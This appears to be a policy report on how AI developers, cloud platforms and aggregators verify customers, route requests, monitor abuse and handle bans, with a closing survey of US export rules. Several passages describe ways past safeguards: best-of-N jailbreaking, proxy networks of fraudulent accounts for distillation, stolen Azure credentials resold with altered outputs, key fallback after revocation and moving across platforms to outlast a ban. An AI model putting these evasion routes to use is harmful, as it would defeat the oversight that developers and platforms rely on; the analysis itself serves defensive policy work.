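OpenRouter's customers must promptly provide any further information it reasonably requests to confirm compliance with a model's terms, or they may lose access. This right is broader than the one in Anthropic's Bedrock terms, which covers compliance with the Usage Policy. OpenRouter could cite Anthropic's ownership restrictions to ask who controls the investment fund behind Pellworth, but like Anthropic, it has no duty to ask.

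Larger customers sign OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) and commit to a minimum yearly spend, so OpenRouter at least has a signed order form from a named company. As of 22 June, the agreement allows that company to offer the service to its own end customers and makes the company solely responsible for any breach of the developers' terms. It doesn't require the company to identify those customers.

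When an OpenRouter enterprise agreement ends, the company's employees may continue as individual account holders under the ordinary terms. Those terms exclude anyone OpenRouter has suspended or removed, but it isn't clear whether that exclusion covers the staff of a company that lost its enterprise account for misuse.

A developer can ask OpenRouter to suspend a customer, and OpenRouter then leaves the customer to resolve the matter with the developer. This would be awkward for Pellworth, which has no Anthropic account when it uses OpenRouter's key. Anthropic might have to ask OpenRouter which customer had been suspended before it could consider an appeal.

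OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes how companies can also register their end users. A company registers each user under an identifier it makes up and can't add a name or country, whereas Anthropic's user profiles have optional fields for both. Deactivating a registered user doesn't block that user's requests. The register helps a company sort its own traffic, but a developer couldn't use it to identify or block anyone.

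### Regional limits

OpenRouter passes on developers' regional limits, such as the one in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, through its contract with customers. They may not use a model if its developer excludes their location or the organisation they act for, and OpenRouter can immediately suspend customers who break this rule.

OpenRouter also tries to tell the company running the model which country each API request came from. It warns that it can't always do so accurately and accepts no responsibility for mistakes. The information is still useful because, without it, a developer would normally see only the location of OpenRouter's servers.

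Cursor, an AI programming application, enforces regional limits in its own software. According to its *Regions and model availability*, it hides models that their developers don't allow in the user's region. Cursor determines the region from the user's IP address, according to a reply in its forum thread *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, so someone in Japan whose traffic passed through China would lose access to the restricted models.

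Cursor suggests that affected users bring their own key if the developer serves their region, but says calls may still fail if the developer blocks the region. If Cursor guesses wrong, a user may still get access this way, because the developer can make its own decision about the region.

Neither OpenRouter's country information nor Cursor's IP check would reveal an excluded owner, because Pellworth's requests would still come from Denmark no matter who controlled the company.

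A regional limit can also depend on which company serves the model. When OpenAI moved to cut off users in China and other unsupported places in 2024, Microsoft said customers in Hong Kong could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, as *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reported. For the rest of China, Microsoft published a guide to switching to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. An aggregator that buys from both OpenAI and Azure could therefore face different lists of permitted places for the same model.

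### What a customer's own key changes

If Pellworth uses its own Anthropic key with OpenRouter, Anthropic can ask Pellworth for verification as it would any direct customer, and can suspend it without affecting OpenRouter's other customers.

This gives the developer a fairly easy way to verify an aggregator's customers. OpenRouter doesn't have to collect passports, and Anthropic needn't trust OpenRouter's description of Pellworth. Pellworth bears most of the inconvenience, since it has to open a second account and loses the single bill that is part of the reason for using an aggregator.

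However, the key may come from a cloud account instead of the developer. OpenRouter's *BYOK* gives instructions for keys from Amazon Bedrock, Azure and Google Cloud. If it supplies a Bedrock key, Pellworth goes through only AWS's checks, which don't include proof of identity for ordinary models.

A key also identifies an account, not the person making the request. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway that sits between a company's software and its model suppliers. With Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)*, a company saves its keys once in Cloudflare's dashboard, so its applications don't have to include them in each request. This is good security practice because fewer people and programs handle the keys. But requests from everyone the company lets through the gateway then reach the model developer under the same account.

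OpenRouter lets administrators limit a stored key to certain models or colleagues. If they set no limits, everyone in the workspace can use the key for every model it covers.

Customers probably can't get the most restricted access through an aggregator by bringing their own key. Anthropic bans API keys in its two higher cyber tiers, so its direct customers there have no key to give an aggregator. OpenAI forbids sharing approved cyber credentials with third parties, which on a natural reading would include OpenRouter.

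### o3 and the rule that customers bring a key

OpenAI has used bring-your-own-key (BYOK) access to make an aggregator's customers deal directly with OpenAI. The best-documented example is o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025.

In June 2025, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News described trying to use o3 with credit already bought from OpenRouter (mfiguiere, *OpenAI dropped the price of o3 by 80%*, 2025). OpenRouter replied that OpenAI required customers to bring their own key for the model. The commenter bought $20 of credit from OpenAI, created a key and tried again with a different programming tool, but OpenAI refused the request because it hadn't verified the commenter's organisation.

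In this case, the rule effectively required verification, although OpenRouter itself checked nothing. A Cursor user had a similar experience with an OpenAI key, according to the forum thread *Extensions that do o3 via OpenAI API key?*. OpenAI wouldn't stream o3's answers (send them piece by piece as the model writes them) until it had verified the user's organisation. The user called the verification relatively easy and then used o3 without trouble.

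The software company Syncfusion (2026) described a further condition in a help page dated 18 March. Its customers needed a key from an OpenAI account at usage tier "Tier 3" or above to use o3 through OpenRouter. Tier 3 generally required at least $100 in payments and seven days since the first payment. This doesn't prove identity, but it slows down someone who wants to open many accounts quickly.

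OpenRouter has since relaxed the requirement for o3. By 17 November 2026, OpenRouter's *o3* page no longer included a BYOK notice, and OpenAI was still the only company serving the model on OpenRouter. If Syncfusion's page was up to date in March, the change came between March and November. OpenRouter doesn't explain the change. OpenAI may have stopped worrying about a model that was by then a year and a half old, or it may have become satisfied with OpenRouter's own controls.

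As of 3 December 2026, OpenRouter's *o3 Pro* page still had a notice that customers needed their own key to use o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power. Its *GPT-6 Astra Pro* page had no such notice on that date, even though OpenAI released that model in September 2026 and it is far more capable than o3-pro.

So the current rule doesn't depend on how capable a model is. A customer has to identify itself to OpenAI to use a 2025 model but can use a much stronger one with OpenRouter credit. The o3-pro notice might be left over from 2025, or OpenAI may now rely on safeguards in its newer models, or on end-user identifiers, in place of the BYOK requirement it used for o3. Neither explanation is documented, and it would be a mistake to cite o3 as evidence that OpenAI currently verifies the people who use its best models through aggregators.

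### One model name, several hosts

A customer of an aggregator chooses a model but often doesn't choose the company that runs it. OpenRouter, for example, sends each request for GPT-6 Astra Pro to either OpenAI or Microsoft, which sells and runs OpenAI's models on Azure. If the first fails, OpenRouter automatically switches to the other. Two requests sent a minute apart can therefore go to companies with different contracts and different people looking for misuse.

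Customers may not notice that they have accepted several sets of terms. Vercel, a web hosting company, tells customers of its gateway on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that using a provider means agreeing to that provider's terms. If the gateway chooses the provider, Pellworth would have to read the terms of every provider on the list to know what it might be agreeing to.

OpenRouter also reserves some hosts for selected customers. On 3 December it listed three standard endpoints for GPT-6 Astra Pro at the same price, one of which was open only to accounts OpenRouter had approved. That endpoint handled 27.1% of the model's tokens. Any customer could use the other two, so the approval requirement didn't restrict access to the model itself. OpenRouter doesn't describe in the listing what it checks before approving an account.

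With bring-your-own-key (BYOK) access, routing can change whose customer Pellworth is. Suppose Pellworth stores keys for Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic, and asks OpenRouter to try them in that order. The table follows the sequence in OpenRouter's example. The last column leaves out anything the hosts learn from monitoring.

| Attempt | Host | Whose key | What the host has checked about Pellworth |
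|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon Bedrock | Pellworth's | Payment method, and possibly the first-time-use form |
| 2 | Google Cloud | Pellworth's | Billing account |
| 3 | Anthropic | Pellworth's | Account details, plus ID if Anthropic asked for it |
| 4 | Amazon Bedrock | OpenRouter's | Nothing |
| 5 | Google Cloud | OpenRouter's | Nothing |
| 6 | Anthropic | OpenRouter's | Nothing |

OpenRouter moves down this list when a key reaches its rate limit or fails for another reason. Pellworth's requests could therefore switch from its own verified account to OpenRouter's with no change in Pellworth's software. This is the default, but customers can prevent it by choosing "Always use for this provider" for their keys.

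The default makes sense for reliability, since most failures are harmless. But a key can also fail because the developer has revoked it, and OpenRouter's instructions include no exception for that case. If Anthropic closed Pellworth's account over a client's misuse, the same client's next request might still reach Claude through OpenRouter's account. OpenRouter could prevent this by not trying the next host after one reports that a key is no longer valid. It may already do so without documenting it.

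Identifiers can partly make up for routing requests across several hosts. Vercel says its gateway keeps a customer's safety identifier with the request when it switches to another provider or model, so each host receives the same value. This helps only if the customer supplies identifiers and the hosts tell each other which ones they have blocked.

A developer that wanted one standard for all these routes could require aggregators to use a single host for certain models. OpenRouter already lets customers restrict a request to one host or exclude others. With only one host allowed, more requests would fail whenever that host had problems.

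### Resale without the developer's permission

OpenRouter's terms forbid customers from reselling API access but allow them to build the service into their own products. When a reseller ignores such a ban, the model developer sees only the account the reseller uses, which may belong to someone else.

The demand comes largely from places where AI companies don't sell their models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises a report by ChinaTalk, which found a network of vendors giving developers in mainland China access to American models. Some sold Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price.

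An honest reseller couldn't survive on that price. If Kestrup, the hypothetical reseller from earlier, bought €100 of Claude usage at the normal rate and sold it for €10, it would lose €90. Sellers who charge so little must be getting access for much less than the normal rate, making money in another way, or delivering something other than Claude. There is evidence for each.

#### Proxy networks and distillation

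Anthropic published the most detailed account of the first two in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's outputs to train competing models.

Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got access through commercial proxy services that resell frontier models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

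These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Outsiders can't check the account records. But even if Anthropic accused the wrong companies, someone still opened thousands of accounts that it later judged to be false, which is a serious problem for customer verification.

The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a small software company could easily reach in a normal week, so looking at them one by one would reveal much less than looking at them together. Making each account more expensive to open would also help, but a check that adds €2 per false account would add only €48,000 across 24,000 accounts, which a well-funded company could afford. Requiring a different real person with a passport for each account would make the operation much harder to run, though not impossible. According to its subtitle, the article on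 ChinaTalk's report also covers middlemen who hijack IDs to resell access.

Anthropic responded partly by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. A developer might want to offer all three groups easier terms. Anthropic also said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. This sharing matters because the networks had spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms, so no single company would have seen all of it.

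#### Microsoft's case over Azure OpenAI

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over resold access to its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group it calls Storm-2139 got into accounts with stolen customer credentials, altered what the services would produce and sold the access. Buyers also received instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

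The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. The civil case disrupted the service and helped Microsoft identify defendants, but only after people had misused the accounts.

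Better identity checks on new Azure customers would have done little to prevent this, because the accounts belonged to genuine companies. The mistake was to assume that whoever holds a customer's key is that customer. Short-lived keys and quick detection of unusual use would have reduced the harm. Honest customers are also at risk, because their names are on the account when a stranger misuses it.

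#### Do unofficial resellers deliver the model they advertise?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide official models without regional restrictions. It identified 17 that had been used for research in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in detail against the developers' official APIs.

The services' performance differed from the official API's by up to 47.21 percentage points on some tests, and their responses to safety tests varied unpredictably. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's outputs with the typical outputs of known models to identify which one is answering. The services failed to match the model they advertised in 45.83% of these tests. Three services are too few to show how common substitution is across the market, but the study shows that some buyers pay for one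 model and receive another.

The 187 papers also show that some customers of unofficial resellers have ordinary purposes. Many probably wanted a lower price or a way to pay from their own country, and might have passed a developer's identity check if it had been open to them. If a developer tightens its checks without offering such people legitimate access, some of them may turn to resellers that don't verify their customers.

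## Who can see misuse and who can stop it

Someone using a stolen key or a resold account has already got past the checks on new customers, so stopping them depends on a company noticing what the account does. The company that runs the model does most of this work, called abuse monitoring, because its servers handle the requests and outputs.

For Claude in Amazon Bedrock, that company is AWS. Under zero operator access, Anthropic's staff couldn't read a customer's requests even if they suspected an attack. Anthropic recommends that customers log their own activity for at least 30 days so they can investigate possible misuse. Bedrock has a service that records prompts and outputs for this purpose.

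These logs could help Pellworth identify which client of its web tool had asked for attack code, if it also recorded which client sent each request. But logging is only a recommendation, and a customer planning an attack has good reason to ignore it.

### What AWS monitors

In early June 2026, AWS's monitoring was fully automated. Classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories, labelled requests and outputs by type of harm and level of confidence. AWS used the scores to look for repeated violations. It didn't store the text, and no person read it.

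AWS also said it might share these scores with the model's developer. In principle, AWS could tell Anthropic that an account had set off a cybersecurity classifier 60 times in a week without revealing what the customer wrote. This protects privacy fairly well, but Anthropic couldn't tell from the number whether the customer was an attacker or a legitimate security testing firm. An attacker whose requests all looked harmless would set off no alerts.

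AWS now keeps more data for some models. According to the European edition of its abuse detection page as of 4 November, AWS keeps flagged requests and outputs for OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on them. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. According to AWS's *Data retention*, by 23 November the Fable rules also covered Fable 5.2, but AWS kept nothing for Claude Opus 4.8.

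Suppose a client of Pellworth splits an attack into 40 requests, and AWS's classifiers flag three of them. If Pellworth uses Fable, AWS has all 40 requests and can piece together what happened. With GPT-6 Astra, AWS has only the three flagged requests. With Opus 4.8, AWS has none of the requests' text, though it might notice that one account set off a classifier three times.

Bedrock rejects a customer's requests to Fable until the customer agrees to human review by AWS, which they do by changing a setting to `aws_review` for their account or for a single project. Customers can avoid Anthropic's first-time-use form by switching to Bedrock's other endpoint, but the review requirement applies on both. AWS, in coordination with the developer, may exempt an account from retention for a particular model.

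If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority. AWS doesn't describe reporting other kinds of misuse to anyone outside the company.

### What reaches Anthropic

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, customers had to let Bedrock share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. AWS warned them that the data would leave its security boundary. A week later, AWS's *Data retention* still said that Anthropic received the data and kept it for up to 30 days.

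The arrangement didn't last long. By 26 July, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* told Bedrock customers that retained data stayed in AWS. AWS introduced the `aws_review` setting with Fable 5.1 in September, as IT Brief Australia reported. By November, AWS shared no content with any developer, even for customers who still had the old sharing setting on. So the data-sharing requirement in AWS's November model card for Mythos 5 was probably out of date.

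AWS doesn't say whether any customer content reached Anthropic before the change, or whether it tells Anthropic when a reviewer confirms misuse. AWS's November abuse detection page no longer mentions sharing classifier scores, though its service terms allow it to share information about a customer's use. Anthropic may therefore depend on AWS's reviewers to apply Anthropic's rules, without learning which customers broke them.

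Anthropic and AWS also seem to disagree about human review on Bedrock. On 2 December, Anthropic said it was limiting its Cyber Verification Program there because safety flags get no human review, but AWS says its staff may review flagged Fable traffic. One explanation is that AWS's review covers only the Fable models, while the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Another is that Anthropic wants its own staff to review customers who have looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic's rules for Google Cloud support the second explanation, because they require customers in the programme to share their data with Anthropic.

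### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and monitors their use. In 2025, it could store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days so that its staff could review suspected abuse. Customers could apply for an exemption, called modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft stopped storing their text for human review but still ran its automated filters. Microsoft may have changed these rules for newer models.

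Claude in Microsoft Foundry works differently because Anthropic operates the service. As of 23 October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required data from Fable use in Foundry to be retained for 30 days. A customer whose Azure subscription has zero data retention, meaning that no company stores its prompts or outputs after the model responds, has to open a separate subscription to use Fable. Two teams at the same company could therefore use the same Azure portal, with Microsoft monitoring one and Anthropic the other.

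On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Anthropic requires customers to turn on data retention for Fable, and the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Anthropic's general policy allows a small group of approved reviewers to read flagged content, and each viewing is recorded in a log they can't alter. The policy doesn't specify whether the reviewers on Google Cloud work for Google or Anthropic.

The table covers Claude on each cloud route and OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock.

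| Model and route | Who keeps requests and outputs | What they keep | Who may read flagged content | Does the developer receive content? | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Bedrock | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | No | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI's closed models in Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No human review described | No | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Fable in Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | No | Nov 2026 |
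| Claude Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | All traffic, 30 days | Approved reviewers | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Fable in Foundry | Presumably Anthropic, as operator | All traffic, 30 days | Approved reviewers | Presumably | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud | All traffic, 30 days | Approved reviewers, employer not stated | Not by default | Oct 2026 |
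| Cyber Verification Program on Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Not fully described | Data sharing required | Not stated | Yes | Dec 2026 |

Some customers have exemptions that let them use these models without data retention. Anthropic may keep flagged content for longer than 30 days, or keep data when the law requires it.

### Anthropic's case for keeping data

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

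The successful request might look fairly ordinary to a classifier that checks it alone, but a system with access to the 299 failures before it would easily recognise the attack. Anthropic makes a similar argument about espionage and data extortion campaigns, in which one group may use several accounts over days or weeks.

Anthropic also wants the data to repair its safeguards. When it had to suspend Fable 5 in June, it said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to find and stop the successful ones quickly. To repair a safeguard, engineers usually need to see the prompt that got past it, so a count of alerts wouldn't be enough.

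### Why customers object

Many companies chose Bedrock because Anthropic wouldn't see their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that this guarantee helped Bedrock pass legal and security reviews. When AWS required data sharing for Fable, companies had to reconsider the legal basis for processing the data, amend their data processing agreements and add Anthropic to their lists of processors.

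The change was a serious concern for some customers. A commenter with health data had the agreement with AWS that US law requires before sharing such data, but didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one for use through Bedrock. A German commenter called the change a deal breaker. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis, pointed out that US authorities could demand European companies' data from Anthropic. But AWS is also a US company, so keeping the data there doesn't remove that risk, though it does mean fewer companies could receive such a demand.

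Securosis argued that AWS had given up its role as a neutral broker and become a "passthrough". Farris also criticised the launch because AWS gave security teams no notice of the sharing setting and logged changes to it under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity. A company that monitored only the usual Bedrock source wouldn't have noticed an employee turning sharing on.

Anthropic mainly argues that someone has to keep the data for a while. Most of these customers objected to Anthropic receiving it. If AWS stores and reviews the data, both sides get much of what they want, which is probably why the arrangement changed within a few months. It still excludes customers who can't let anyone outside their company read their data.

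A misuser who spreads requests across AWS, Google Cloud and a direct Anthropic account is also harder to recognise when each platform keeps its own data. Each company would have only part of the evidence, and perhaps none would have enough to act. The proxy networks that Anthropic described in February did roughly this, mixing Anthropic's own API with third-party cloud platforms.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

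Anthropic announced another compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September after customers raised concerns about data retention, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The main change lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities.

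If the systems find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the design doesn't require Anthropic's employees to review anything. Customers can choose whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

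Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. One bank quoted in the announcement said it kept custody of its data while Anthropic operated the detection. It's less clear who will operate the detection on Bedrock. AWS (2026) said it built EFS with Anthropic and plans to let customers use their own keys and storage with the automated checks. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* discusses EFS alongside OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing.

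EFS should work well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key or if an employee is using Claude to write malware, and it can investigate faster than Anthropic could. Pellworth would also be the right company to alert about a client, because only Pellworth knows who its clients are.

EFS works much less well when the customer is the attacker. A shell company that set up EFS would receive the alerts about its own attack and could delete them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would receive copies of the alerts, or what would happen if a customer ignored one. Anthropic can reduce this risk by offering EFS only to companies it has good reason to trust, but then EFS depends heavily on customer verification.

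#### Zero retention before EFS is ready

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, this exemption runs through 31 December 2026. AWS will then keep these customers' traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. So in the autumn, some of Anthropic's largest customers were using its most capable generally available model without the data retention that Anthropic considers necessary to detect the most sophisticated misuse.

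This is defensible if the main worry is dishonest customers, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal group. But Anthropic reported in the same announcement that some recent misuse had involved stolen enterprise credentials. A thief with an exempt bank's key would be more likely to go unnoticed than one who opened a new account.

#### The cyber programme

Anthropic requires customers in the Cyber Verification Program to allow data retention so that it can help monitor and reduce cyber misuse. Its safeguards block fewer requests from these customers, so it has to rely more on finding misuse afterwards. The usual human review isn't available on Bedrock, and EFS would replace it with automated detection and the customer's own reviewers.

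Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme's models without retention, as long as they only do security work on their own systems. Such an organisation could have both looser safeguards and no stored record of its requests. Anthropic would then depend almost entirely on having approved the right organisation, and on that organisation protecting its account.

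### Does a ban follow a customer to another platform?

Suppose Anthropic catches Pellworth breaking its Usage Policy and bans Pellworth's direct account. Anthropic also runs Claude Platform on AWS, so it could block Pellworth there without AWS's help. But Pellworth would have a separate organisation on that platform, and Anthropic would have to notice that it and the banned account belonged to the same firm, perhaps from the firm's name or an email address.

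If Pellworth uses Claude in Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to act, and AWS would have to find the right account. Neither company has published a procedure for this. Pellworth might therefore be able to keep using Claude after a ban through the AWS account its founder opened for web hosting, at least until someone linked that account to the ban.

Anthropic would more easily recognize a company in the Cyber Verification Program, though it would know only the cloud accounts the company had chosen to link. Anthropic has also said it shares technical indicators of misuse with cloud providers, but hasn't specified whether they include the names of banned customers.

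A ban could be just as hard to pass along in the other direction. When AWS detects a possible violation, it may email questions to the address on the customer's account. If the customer doesn't comply or reply, AWS may suspend access to one model or all of Bedrock. Pellworth could lose access just because its founder no longer reads the email address they used six years ago.

AWS doesn't describe notifying Anthropic of such a suspension, so Pellworth's direct Anthropic account would probably keep working. Claude Platform on AWS is a separate service from Bedrock, so it might keep working too if AWS had blocked only Bedrock. If AWS closed the whole account, Pellworth would lose its login to both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

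Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on several platforms and switch when one fails. This is useful during an outage, but it also gives a company with accounts on two platforms an alternative if one bans it. A shared list of bans would make it harder to get around a ban this way, but it would also spread any mistake to every platform, and an honest firm might have to appeal to several companies to get its access back.

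### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can withdraw a whole model much more easily than it can ban one customer. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June to comply with the US government's order, but it couldn't switch them off on AWS's servers itself. According to InfoQ, AWS updated its launch announcement on 12 June to say that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users.

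The suspension also covered Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. When the government lifted its controls, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that access was returning on all three cloud platforms. Other Claude models weren't affected.

AWS could carry out this suspension without knowing who any customer was, because it only had to stop serving two models. Excluding only foreign nationals would have been much harder. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

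Fable 5's return was less uniform. Anthropic restored it on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model would return to Bedrock the next day. She added that AWS's testers had worked with Anthropic to strengthen the model's safeguards, so a platform can help prevent misuse of a model it didn't design.

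Before the government lifted the wider controls, access to Mythos 5 was still limited to about 100 approved US organisations, under an exception dating from 26 June. This exception was practical because there were few organisations and each had already been approved. Neither Anthropic nor AWS had a comparable list for Fable 5, which any Bedrock customer could use.

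## What the law requires of developers, platforms and resellers

Anthropic apparently broke no law in June 2026 by not knowing which of Fable 5's users were foreign nationals. As of December, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act seems to require a company to check an ordinary customer's identity before selling it access to a hosted model. Sanctions and export controls come closest, since they prohibit some sales, but they mostly leave the seller to work out how to avoid those sales.

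### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a stricter rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to check the identity of their foreign customers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, describes IaaS as remote access to servers, storage, networking and virtualisation.

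Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program setting out how it would collect and verify foreign customers' details. These included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses, and who owned or controlled a corporate customer. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

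The proposal would also have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran their own customer identification programmes, according to Crowell & Moring. Providers would have had to report on those programmes to Commerce, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

Commerce doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order when he returned to office, but the identification programme came from an order he had signed in January 2021, so Commerce may still have the authority to revive it.

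Even a final rule would probably not have covered customers who only use a hosted model. The 2021 order defines IaaS as a service on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined". A customer can install almost anything on a server rented from AWS, but sending a prompt to Claude in Bedrock means using software that AWS and Anthropic have already chosen.

AWS would still have had to verify Pellworth, because the firm also uses its AWS account for web hosting. Anthropic would have had no such duty if Pellworth bought Claude directly, and an aggregator that sells only model access would have had none either.

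### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS has since regulated cloud computing by controlling the supply of chips. Its interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

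The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies receive at one data centre or across several linked ones.

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies in these countries must identify their end users. The rule does this indirectly, through chip suppliers. To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew,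 unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to find out who owns its customers.

BIS had used licence conditions in a similar way before. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company receiving certain chips in China had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

#### Could it cover a hosted model?

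The November rule might apply to customers of a hosted model because, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers access through an intermediary. Anyone who uses remote access to train models for restricted companies or supply models to them also needs a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

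Suppose an American developer rents chips in Sweden to run its model, and an aggregator sells the model to companies with Chinese parents. The Swedish data centre's only customer is American, but on Jones Day's reading, its operator might still need a licence if those companies used enough computing power. To find out, the operator would have to ask the developer, which would have to ask the aggregator.

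It isn't clear how BIS would measure this. A company that rents 800 chips has a fixed amount of computing power, but one that sends prompts shares chips with many other customers, and its share changes constantly. If a Chinese company bought Pellworth, the firm's 25 employees would on their own use far less computing power than the threshold, though their use might count toward the data centre's total.

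Whether the rule applies also depends on where the chips are. It doesn't cover chips in US data centres, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it has no exception for overseas data centres run by US companies. Under its new owner, Pellworth's requests might count if AWS handled them in Stockholm but not in Virginia.

BIS also removed a special export classification for the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The new licence requirement therefore depends on the chips that run a model. This requirement is poorly suited to the concerns behind Anthropic's access tiers, because someone can plan a serious cyberattack with far less computing power than 758 H100s provide.

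#### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS previously advised that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity, because the seller didn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new legislation. A company challenging the rule could cite both points.

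BIS now argues that a 2023 rule already restricted some of this business. Data centres that were above the new threshold before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS may still change the details.

### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let Commerce require an export licence before a foreign company uses controlled technology over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate.

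The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but not this one.

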